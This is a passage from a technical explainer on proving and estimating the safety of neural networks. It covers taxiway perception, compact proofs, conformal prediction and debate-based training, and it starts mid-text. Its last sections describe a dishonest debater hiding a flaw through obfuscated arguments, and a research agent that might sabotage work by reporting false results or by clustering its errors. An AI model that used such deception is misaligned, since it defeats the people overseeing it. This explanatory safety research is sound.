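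*Safe-SDL* accounts for this problem mathematically by requiring that, in every state the engineers count as safe, some available action can keep the system within the safe set. "Below 73 °C" meets this requirement, but "below 90 °C" does not. If the recipe works at 65 °C, the engineers can set the limit at 73 °C minus a margin for the delay between checks, and let a neural network control the system within the remaining range.

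If the recipe only works at 80 °C, no recoverable set contains the operating point. Simplex then has nothing to switch to, and a shield has no safe action to permit. Even a perfect monitor could only predict the accident, not prevent it. The engineers could change the equipment or the procedure, for instance by installing stronger cooling or adding one chemical so slowly that little of it builds up unreacted. Otherwise the safety argument depends on the learned controller again, and they need evidence about the network itself.

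The same problem can arise for part of a task. An aircraft that stops partway across a runway satisfies both of TaxiNet's safety properties but is in the path of the next landing. Stopping is a safe fallback only if the definition of harm leaves out other aircraft.

### How often the assumption fails

When neither a proof nor a fallback is available, engineers can estimate how often the network's errors would lead to harm. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) makes this estimate for TaxiNet without a monitor, using a grid with five positions and three headings.

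They first separated the test images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, TaxiNet made 499 correct estimates from the dark images and 621 that had the aircraft pointing to one side.

For each true state, such counts give the probability of each possible estimate. The controller and the motion model determine what follows from each estimate, so combining them with these probabilities gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. Multiplying the one-step probabilities over 20 steps gives the chance of reaching an error during one period of constant lighting. Periods can then be combined in any order without repeating the calculation.

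The table gives the results for two periods in a row, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the centre line and pointing straight. Each figure is the worst case over all such starts.

| Lighting | Chance of an error in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

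Most of the 3.0% comes from bad starts. In bright light, the chance is 0.9% from a centred start and 22.1% from the worst one, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 22.1% ≈ 3.0%. The pooled figure applies to lighting that changes at random at every step, which does not happen on any taxiway. It would badly mislead an operator who taxis at night.

Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for runs of any length. Suppose some condition on the starting probabilities limits the chance of an error in one period to ε, and the condition holds again at the end of every period without an error. Then the chance of an error within k periods is at most

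1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In bright light, ε can be 0.01, so the bound passes 50% after 69 periods. If the lighting can switch between bright and dark in any order, the best ε Watson and colleagues find is about 0.306, and the bound reaches 97% after ten periods. They point out that the bound is not tight, so the true risk may be lower.

The rule is a theorem, but it uses measured probabilities. In slides, Păsăreanu warns that such estimates can differ from the true values and describes a tool that adds confidence intervals. The calculation also treats every image as a new random draw, an assumption that is harder to fix. Consecutive images from a moving aircraft show the same skid marks and shadows, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. Several errors in the same direction are more dangerous in quick succession than spread over a long run.

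### Proofs and tests in one argument

An engineer may have a proof for the controller, a manufacturer's guarantee for a sensor and only test results for the network. ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues built, combines all three in one argument. Each component has a contract, and the tool records whether the evidence for the contract is a proof checked in Lean, a series of simulations or an assumption the user entered.

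Every contract has a lower bound p on the probability that it holds, and a confidence c in that bound. A proof has p = 1. If the system needs two contracts at once, the combined values are

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂

For example, if two contracts each hold in at least 99% of runs, both hold in at least 98%. The formula for p adds the two chances of failure, so it remains valid even if the failures tend to coincide.

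In the emergency braking example with three distance sensors, the makers' guarantees for the radar and laser both apply in 35% of the simulated situations. A proof covers those, so the tool runs all its tests on the other 65%. After eight hours, it had established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Eight hours of testing the system as a whole gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, which the combined method exceeded in 15 minutes.

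In the drone example, the drone has to keep a set distance from a wall and the ground in windy conditions. The makers' guarantees and a proof cover 53% of the situations, so only 47% still need testing. The bound on failures fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, as one would expect.

A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in one run out of 18, which no regulator would accept for real brakes. More testing would help, but the bound cannot exceed 99% however well the perception system performs, because the argument assumes that full braking slows the car as required in at least 99% of runs. Going above 99% would also require better evidence about the brakes.

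The division into contracts also means that retraining the camera network requires new tests only of the perception system. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, whereas Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. The tool uses the contracts to generate the statements that the AI must prove, so the AI cannot substitute easier ones.

The tests take place in a simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They also assume that all the evidence is independent, so the tool can multiply the confidences. If engineers measured the sensors' accuracy and the car's braking with the same badly calibrated instrument, both results could be wrong for the same reason, and the tool could not detect this.

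## Proving performance from a network's internal structure

The braking argument built with ScenicProver had only test results, and no proof, for the camera's network. A robustness proof would not fill that gap, because it does not show how often the network is right. The argument needs a proved lower bound on accuracy, such as a theorem that the network answers correctly on at least 95% of all inputs, or of inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

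Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give such theorems the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

M is the trained network, t is a random input and l is the correct answer for t. The score f is 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is the average over the distribution, so the left-hand side is the true accuracy. The proved bound is b. The theorem allows some wrong answers, but it requires exact definitions of the correct answer and of the distribution. Nobody has either definition for photographs of pedestrians. Guarantees based on sampled data need statistical assumptions instead.

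### Running every input

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, the simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all of them and count the right answers. The record of that computation is a valid proof that requires no understanding of the network, and it gives the best possible bound because b equals the true accuracy.

A proof that runs the network on every possible input becomes too long as the number of inputs grows. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers between 0 and 63. The longest sequences they could test exhaustively had K = 4, which gives 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million sequences. With K = 10 there would be about 10¹⁸. For a colour image with 150,528 pixel values, each with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits.

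At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation. The useful proofs lie in between. Each combines a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design with a record of that calculation for one particular network. The general argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is a good measure of the proof's length.

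### How the networks find the largest number

The researchers examined the weights to find out how the networks do the task. Each network has a single attention layer, which combines information from the four positions in three steps:

1. The layer gives each number a share of attention. The share grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1.
2. Each number raises the score of the same number as an answer, in proportion to its share.
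3. The network outputs the number with the highest score.

For the sequence 5, 9, 30, 31, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 31, about 23% to 30, and almost none to 5 and 9, so it answers 31. The other terms in the network's formula matter little. When the researchers set the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers to zero, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

This account makes a shorter proof possible. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 9, for example, attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 12 cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on every sequence that ends in 9, has 40 as its largest number and uses at most one of 5 and 12, it is also right on this one. A proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which reduces the cases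 from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³. The resulting bound is weaker, because if the network fails on one of the simpler sequences, the proof has to count the original sequence as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

Proofs can be made shorter still by using more of the explanation of how the network works. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so these proofs group all numbers well below the maximum and check only the worst case. If that check fails, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

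| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also keep only the main pattern in the attention weights | 4 million | 67.5% |
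| The same, with a cruder bound on what that leaves out | 4 million | 28.4% |

The correction for shared variables doubles the bound and takes almost no extra computation. The proof finds the worst case of each part of the formula separately, so without the correction it can treat a number that two parts share as 3 in one and 60 in the other. Interval bounds have the same weakness. The correction moves most of the shared dependence into one part before the proof takes the worst cases.

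Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: running every input, the three-number proof, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. They applied these strategies to 151 networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They also tested the approach on 604 networks with other values of K. Because the general argument holds for any weights, a retrained network needs only a new calculation to get a valid bound, though the bound may be worse.

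An explanation that fits the network more closely gives a better bound. The last two proofs in the table assume that attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. In the actual networks, this pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varies. Networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. A proved bound can therefore also test an explanation, since one that leaves out something important will produce a poor bound.

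### How small errors add up

No explanation fits a trained network exactly, so a proof has to allow for the remaining error. Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and replacing each matrix with its main component left only small errors. But the researchers knew no reason why these errors would not reinforce one another, so the proof had to assume that they did. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

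A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an explanation reproduces each layer of a network to within 0.01, and each layer can at most double an error that it receives. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general rule for the error ε after each layer:

ε(this layer) ≤ K · ε(previous layer) + new error

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound grows as 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31, 0.63, 1.27. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the right answer always leads the best wrong answer by 1 point, and that ε limits the error in this lead. With six layers, the lead is at least 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so the network is right on every input. With seven layers, the lower bound on the lead falls to 1 − 1.27 = −0.27, so the proof no longer establishes that any answer is right, and the proved accuracy drops from 100% to 0%.

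The real network may be nearly perfect. If the errors are unrelated, and a typical layer leaves the size of an error unchanged, they partly cancel and add up to about 0.01 × √7 ≈ 0.026. A proof can use this estimate only if someone proves that the errors are unrelated, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why they are unrelated.

### Proofs for other networks

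The approach has worked on at least one other mathematical task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn a rule for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proved bounds were close to the true accuracy.

In both cases, people had to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how a computer could build the proof using a crosscoder. This is an auxiliary network that describes activity in many layers with one short list of features. Tests on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories gave informative bounds inside individual layers, but the errors were too large to give one for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. Adding a penalty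 to the crosscoder's training should make later proofs easier, because it raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60% while the crosscoder's descriptions stayed almost as accurate.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves a more limited property of GPT-2. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler replacement for one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff bound how much the replacement can differ from the original when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. In layer 6, special training reduced this bound by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features in a sentence provably stayed among the strongest. The verifier cannot follow a sentence through the whole model, so it restarts at each layer from a region built around sampled activations.

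### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix all the other parts at constant values, often zero, and compare its output with that of the full network. The usual methods make this comparison on sampled inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove it for continuous regions of inputs. Their first guarantee is

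for every z in the region, ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_G is the network, f_C is the circuit with the other parts fixed, and the region consists of the surroundings of chosen images. The researchers place the network and the circuit side by side, give them the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

A second guarantee deals with the constants. It requires the circuit's output on a fixed image to stay within δ of the network's, even if the other parts are set to any values they could take for inputs in a region.

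The experiments used small image classifiers from the verification literature. Circuits consisted of individual units in the classifiers for handwritten digits and of filters in the classifiers for other images. The table shows the results for the first guarantee.

| Images | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
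| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 units | 15.8 units | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Taxiway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits met the guarantee, and they were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second, but most of its circuits could disagree with the network somewhere in the region.

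Shrinking a circuit by removing one part at a time can stop too early, because some parts can only be removed together. For example, if a circuit computes "x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁", removing either x₁ changes the answer, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues also prove that this problem cannot occur if adding parts never makes an acceptable circuit unacceptable, and they give conditions on the two guarantees that ensure this property.

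These guarantees establish that the circuit agrees with the network, not that the network is correct. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit will do the same. Like robustness proofs, the guarantees hold only near the chosen images.

### Estimates instead of bounds

The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024). A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including by accident, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but since nobody knows of a relevant pattern in the digits, it is reasonable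 to treat them as random and estimate one tenth.

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It estimates a quantity from a network's structure, treating terms as independent until someone points out a connection, and then revising the estimate. In the seven-layer example, it would put the error at about 0.026 and the lead at about 0.97, while the proof could only show that the lead was at least −0.27. A visiting researcher at ARC applied the idea to the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

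ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting, which adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of one fair coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

- **No explanation.** If each output were a coin toss, 256 TRUEs in a row would be worth 256 bits.
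- **The last gate is an OR.** Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
- **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Including this pattern costs another 15 bits and lowers the total only slightly, to 107.17.
- **One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other.** Checking the remaining gates costs 7 more bits. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

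The last explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation need not be one. The score depends on what else could have happened. For example, the final OR would take more than 1 bit to specify if the gate could have been of a third type.

For a trained network, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the total with the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this standard to tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, the explanation takes about 40 bits and predicts the error rate of 1 in 13,000 almost exactly, which ARC considers a full understanding. ARC "more or less" understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, which is right 95.3% of the time.

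### Competing with random sampling

*Competing with sampling* describes a more practical test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025. An estimate from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible, given suitable information about the structure.

The estimate must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. ARC's method would estimate 100 in a million, or 0.0001, until someone found a reason for the pattern.

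By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on some mathematical problems with random elements, and was making progress on networks with one trained layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then presented results for networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each unit's average value and how pairs of units vary together, without running the network on any input. Versions that use more computation also track groups of three or four units.

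On networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked groups of four did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around two in a million, with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including even one such event.

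Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a certain class of activation functions, their method beats sampling on average once the layers are wide enough. The average is over networks with random weights, so the theorem does not bound the error for any particular network. It also does not apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

### Can an estimate replace a proof?

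Safety arguments already contain estimates, such as a brake's failure rate. If the best proof only shows that a network is right at least 0% of the time, a good estimate is more informative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that properties of large models can have short heuristic arguments even when they have no short proof.

The potential gain is greatest for rare failures. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

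But if the three conditions share a cause, they might occur together one time in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². Butler and Finelli warned about the same mistake in calculations that assume separately written programs fail independently. Unlike a proved bound on accuracy, which can only err by being too pessimistic, a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction. It is likely to be most misleading when training or an attacker has created a connection that nobody has found.

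Surprise accounting could show when the search for connections has gone far enough, but ARC has met that standard only for networks with 10 and perhaps 32 parameters. Testing can't substitute for that standard when events are very rare. Wu and colleagues could compare their estimates with about 17 billion samples because their networks were small, but that many samples couldn't confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

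Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some networks can also have hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection of their weights can reveal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), but it does not yet have a general way to describe that structure or use it in an estimate.

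A safety argument that uses a heuristic estimate must also assume that the connections the estimate ignores are too weak to matter. Nobody can yet check this assumption for a large trained network, so for now such an estimate could help engineers decide where to test, but it can't serve as a proof. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks good explanations of network behaviour very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

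## Guarantees that depend on data and training

Gross and colleagues could prove how accurate a network is because they knew every possible input and its right answer. With camera images, engineers have only a sample, so they need theorems to draw conclusions from it about the images the network will process later. These conclusions hold only if the data arose in the way the theorems assume. Similarly, the conclusions of theorems about how to train honest AI systems hold only if training produces the result the theorems assume.

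### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose the m training examples are independent draws from one distribution. If someone fixed a network before seeing the examples, the chance that its error rate on them falls at least ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2mε²). But training chooses a network because it does well on the examples, and among enough candidates some will do well by luck. The simplest bound therefore adds up this chance over all the networks that training could have produced. If there are |H| of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

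true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Computer scientists call this a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to 1 − δ and "approximately" to the square root.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the true error rate of a tiny controller with ten 8-bit weights, and so 2⁸⁰ possible settings, to at most 5.4 percentage points above its training error rate. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the margin is roughly 3,300 percentage points, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The bound for this network remains uninformative with fewer than about 11 million examples.

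PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of possible networks with a measure of how much training changed the weights. Before seeing the data, engineers choose a probability distribution P over weights, such as the one that generates the random starting weights. After training they choose another distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

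average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If the network works almost as well with slightly altered weights, Q can be broad and the divergence much smaller than ln|H|. With 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, the square root is about 0.2. That is no longer empty, but an error rate up to 20 points above the training figure is no use for a brake. Once the divergence exceeds about 120,000, this bound is empty too. It also applies to networks drawn at random from Q, not to the particular network in the car.

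For a single trained network, testing on fresh images usually limits the error rate more tightly than a generalisation bound does. If the network makes no errors on 300 such images, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on its error rate at 95% confidence, however many weights it has. Generalisation bounds are more useful for explaining why learning works than for supporting a safety argument. Both methods assume that their samples come from the distribution the network will face in use.

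### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a range, or a set of answers, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the delivery robot, it can limit how far the network overestimates the distance to a pedestrian. The usual version of the method has three steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the network is dangerously wrong. Here it is the estimated distance minus the true distance.
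2. Calculate the score for n labelled images that played no part in training. This is the calibration.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 calibration images and a 1% target, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.4 metres, the robot subtracts 0.4 metres from every new estimate, and the pedestrian is at least as far away as the reduced estimate with a probability of 99%.

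The proof assumes that the score of a new image and the 999 calibration scores are exchangeable. This means that changing their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 990 or lower, which has a probability of 990/1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves the general theorem and notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution.

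The proof uses no facts about the network. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not require the predictive model to be correct. Even a useless network gets a valid guarantee, but its threshold might be 10 metres, so the robot would hardly move.

Conformal prediction does not avoid the limits of testing, because small error rates still take a lot of data. With fewer than 99 calibration images, a 1% error target requires a score larger than any in the calibration set, so the only valid range is unlimited. A target of one error in a billion would need at least 999,999,999 images.

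### Night scenes and the 99% average

Suppose the error exceeds the threshold in half of all night scenes and never by day, and that night makes up 2% of driving. The overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01

The network meets its 99% target even though it fails half the time at night. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only an average over day and night together. About 20 of the 999 calibration images would show night scenes, and the worst scores among those 20 could all lie above the threshold without affecting the guarantee.

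Engineers who notice the problem can calibrate separately for night. They need at least 99 night images for a 1% target, which means collecting about 5,000 ordinary images. They might then want to calibrate separately for rain, children, and rain at night. They can't do this for every scene, because the same camera image almost never occurs twice, and they won't do it for conditions nobody has thought of.

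The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the images are drawn independently, about one in twenty sets of 999 images leads to a true error rate above 1.6%. To be 95% confident that this robot's error rate is at most 1%, the engineers should use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th.

### When the data change

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee even when the calculation is correct, because the new scenes are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. If the robot moves to a northern city for the winter and 40% of its driving is at night, its failure rate rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, twenty times the target.

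If engineers know how the conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration scores. Each night image now counts 0.40/0.02 = 20 times and each day image 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61 times. This correction requires three things:

- The engineers know the new proportions, or can estimate them well.
- Night scenes in the new city resemble the night scenes in the calibration set, and the same is true of day scenes.
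- Every condition the robot will meet occurs in the calibration set. If none of the images shows snow, no weight can make up for that.

Reweighting also requires more data. A new night scene has a weight of 20 in a total of about 1,020, or 2%. Its score is unknown, so the method has to allow for it being the highest of all, and its 2% weight already exceeds the permitted 1%. The corrected range for night scenes is therefore unlimited until the engineers have roughly twice as many calibration images.

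*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) protects against a family of shifts, but an engineer must choose the family in advance. Successive video frames are a separate problem because they depend on one another. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) allows for such data by lowering the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − α − η. To calculate η, an engineer needs a further assumption about how strong the dependence is.

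Li and colleagues treat the absence of distribution shift as an assumption that tests can refute. For the robot, about 2 of the next 200 scores should exceed the threshold. With exchangeable data, 10 or more would exceed it less than once in 1,000 times. If that happened, the engineers would have good reason to withdraw the assumption.

However, these scores require the true distances, which are not available in service. A run-time monitor can compare properties of the images, such as brightness, without labels, but it would miss some important changes. If a school opens nearby, for example, more of the pedestrians will be children, and the network may mistake a child close to the robot for an adult further away, even though the image has ordinary brightness.

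No test can prove that calibration data are exchangeable with future data, because that depends on how the future data will be produced. Exchangeability can be proved only when people control how the data are drawn. Suppose a hospital uses a random number generator to pick 999 calibration scans from an archive of 100,000. Those scans are exchangeable with the rest of the archive whatever they show, so the conformal guarantee holds for a scan picked at random from the rest. It does not extend to the scans the hospital makes next year, perhaps with a new machine.

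### Training by debate

Some researchers want a theorem about the procedure used to train advanced AI systems. Developers train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. If a question is too hard for people to judge, the reward may go to an answer that is persuasive but wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue about an answer, narrowing their disagreement until a person has to judge only one small claim. In a dispute over a large piece of software, for instance, the final claim might be that a particular version of a library is installed.

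Debate has a known weakness to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that x is not prime, but neither can calculate its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater does not know which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose.

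Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and supports its answer with a few subclaims.
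3. Only then does the estimator give probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains if these point the way it said, and loses if they point the other way.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for the estimator's probability of that subclaim.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the subclaims.

The estimator can now give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover cannot determine which of these probabilities are very inaccurate, so on average it gains very little.

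### What the debate theorem requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. There are four main conditions:

- **Provability.** For almost all questions, the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument.
- **Stability.** For almost all questions, small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most p, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρp, for a fixed number ρ.
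- **Human judgement.** The theorem treats the human judge as the source of truth in the last round. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of claim, the "correct" answer in the theorem is wrong as well.
- **Equilibrium.** The estimator responds to the prover almost as well as it can, and the prover can hardly improve its reward given that response.

Stability depends on the form of the argument. Suppose four of six studies found a drug effective, and the claim is that most of them did. One mistake among the four overturns the claim. If each of the four has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has up to a 4% chance of failing, so ρ = 4. For a mathematical proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean.

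The conditions become strict as the argument gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the theorem divides the permitted failure rate by 4⁴ = 256. For a prover that is right 95% of the time, ε is 0.01, so provability and stability may each fail on at most 0.01/256 of questions, or 1 in 25,600. The two systems must also be within about 0.00004 of their best possible rewards, in a game whose last round alone can give a reward of 1. These figures are sufficient for the theorem, but debate may well work without meeting them.

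Without stability, an honest prover may lose, which makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the estimator can still defeat false arguments on average. The proof guarantees that a good estimator exists and that it needs not much more computation than the prover, though only in the loose sense of complexity theory. For six subclaims per round and the figures above, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of about 1.7 × 10¹⁴. The procedure for constructing it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run that procedure, and the proof does not show whether ordinary training would find a good estimator.

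The theorem also had to be corrected, because an early version defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake.

### The premises of a debate-based safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out what else a developer would have to show. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a sealed data centre and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument has four main claims: training has reached the equilibrium, the system is mostly honest at that equilibrium, it stays honest in use, and its remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

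Since nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary full debate. The full debate would follow every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge for each branch, and would be far too large to run. An AI system that imitates human judges would do most of the judging.

| Premise | Support in the sketch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models that play the equilibrium exist and need only realistic computing power | A proof about the debate rules | Theorem |
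| Training has settled | Rewards have levelled off and the outputs look reasonable | Measurable |
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | A theorem about much simpler games | Neither |
| The main obstacle is models that avoid exploring good strategies | "Mostly a hunch" | Neither |
| The models have explored those strategies | No reliable method yet | Neither |
| Debate approximates the full debate | A proof about the debate rules | Theorem |
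| The full debate would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Neither |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Measurable where someone knows the answer |
| The imitation judge is faithful | Tests of its ability to deceive | Partly measurable |
| The arguments are stable | Left blank | Neither |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training | Measurable only in part |
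| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Expert analysis of possible attacks | Neither |
| Z bad actions in one run are unlikely | A calculation from the error rate | Theorem, if its inputs are right |

The premise about the full debate may not hold, because a debater could use a word in different senses in two subclaims. Each judge would see only one branch and might miss the inconsistency, so a false conclusion could survive even the full debate. Some older versions of debate let a debater question the opponent about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

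The calculation about Z bad actions has the same problem as the night scenes. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The average is then one bad action per run. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a run is roughly one in 9 million. But the average would also be one if every tenth run had 10 bad actions and the others had none, and the chance of sabotage would then be 10%. An agent that wanted to sabotage the research would have a reason to concentrate its errors this way. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, but an average error rate does not show how the errors cluster.

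*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters can disclose undesirable information in what they write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally because they mostly justify a system after its development, whereas engineers in established practice use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues themselves say that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

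### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

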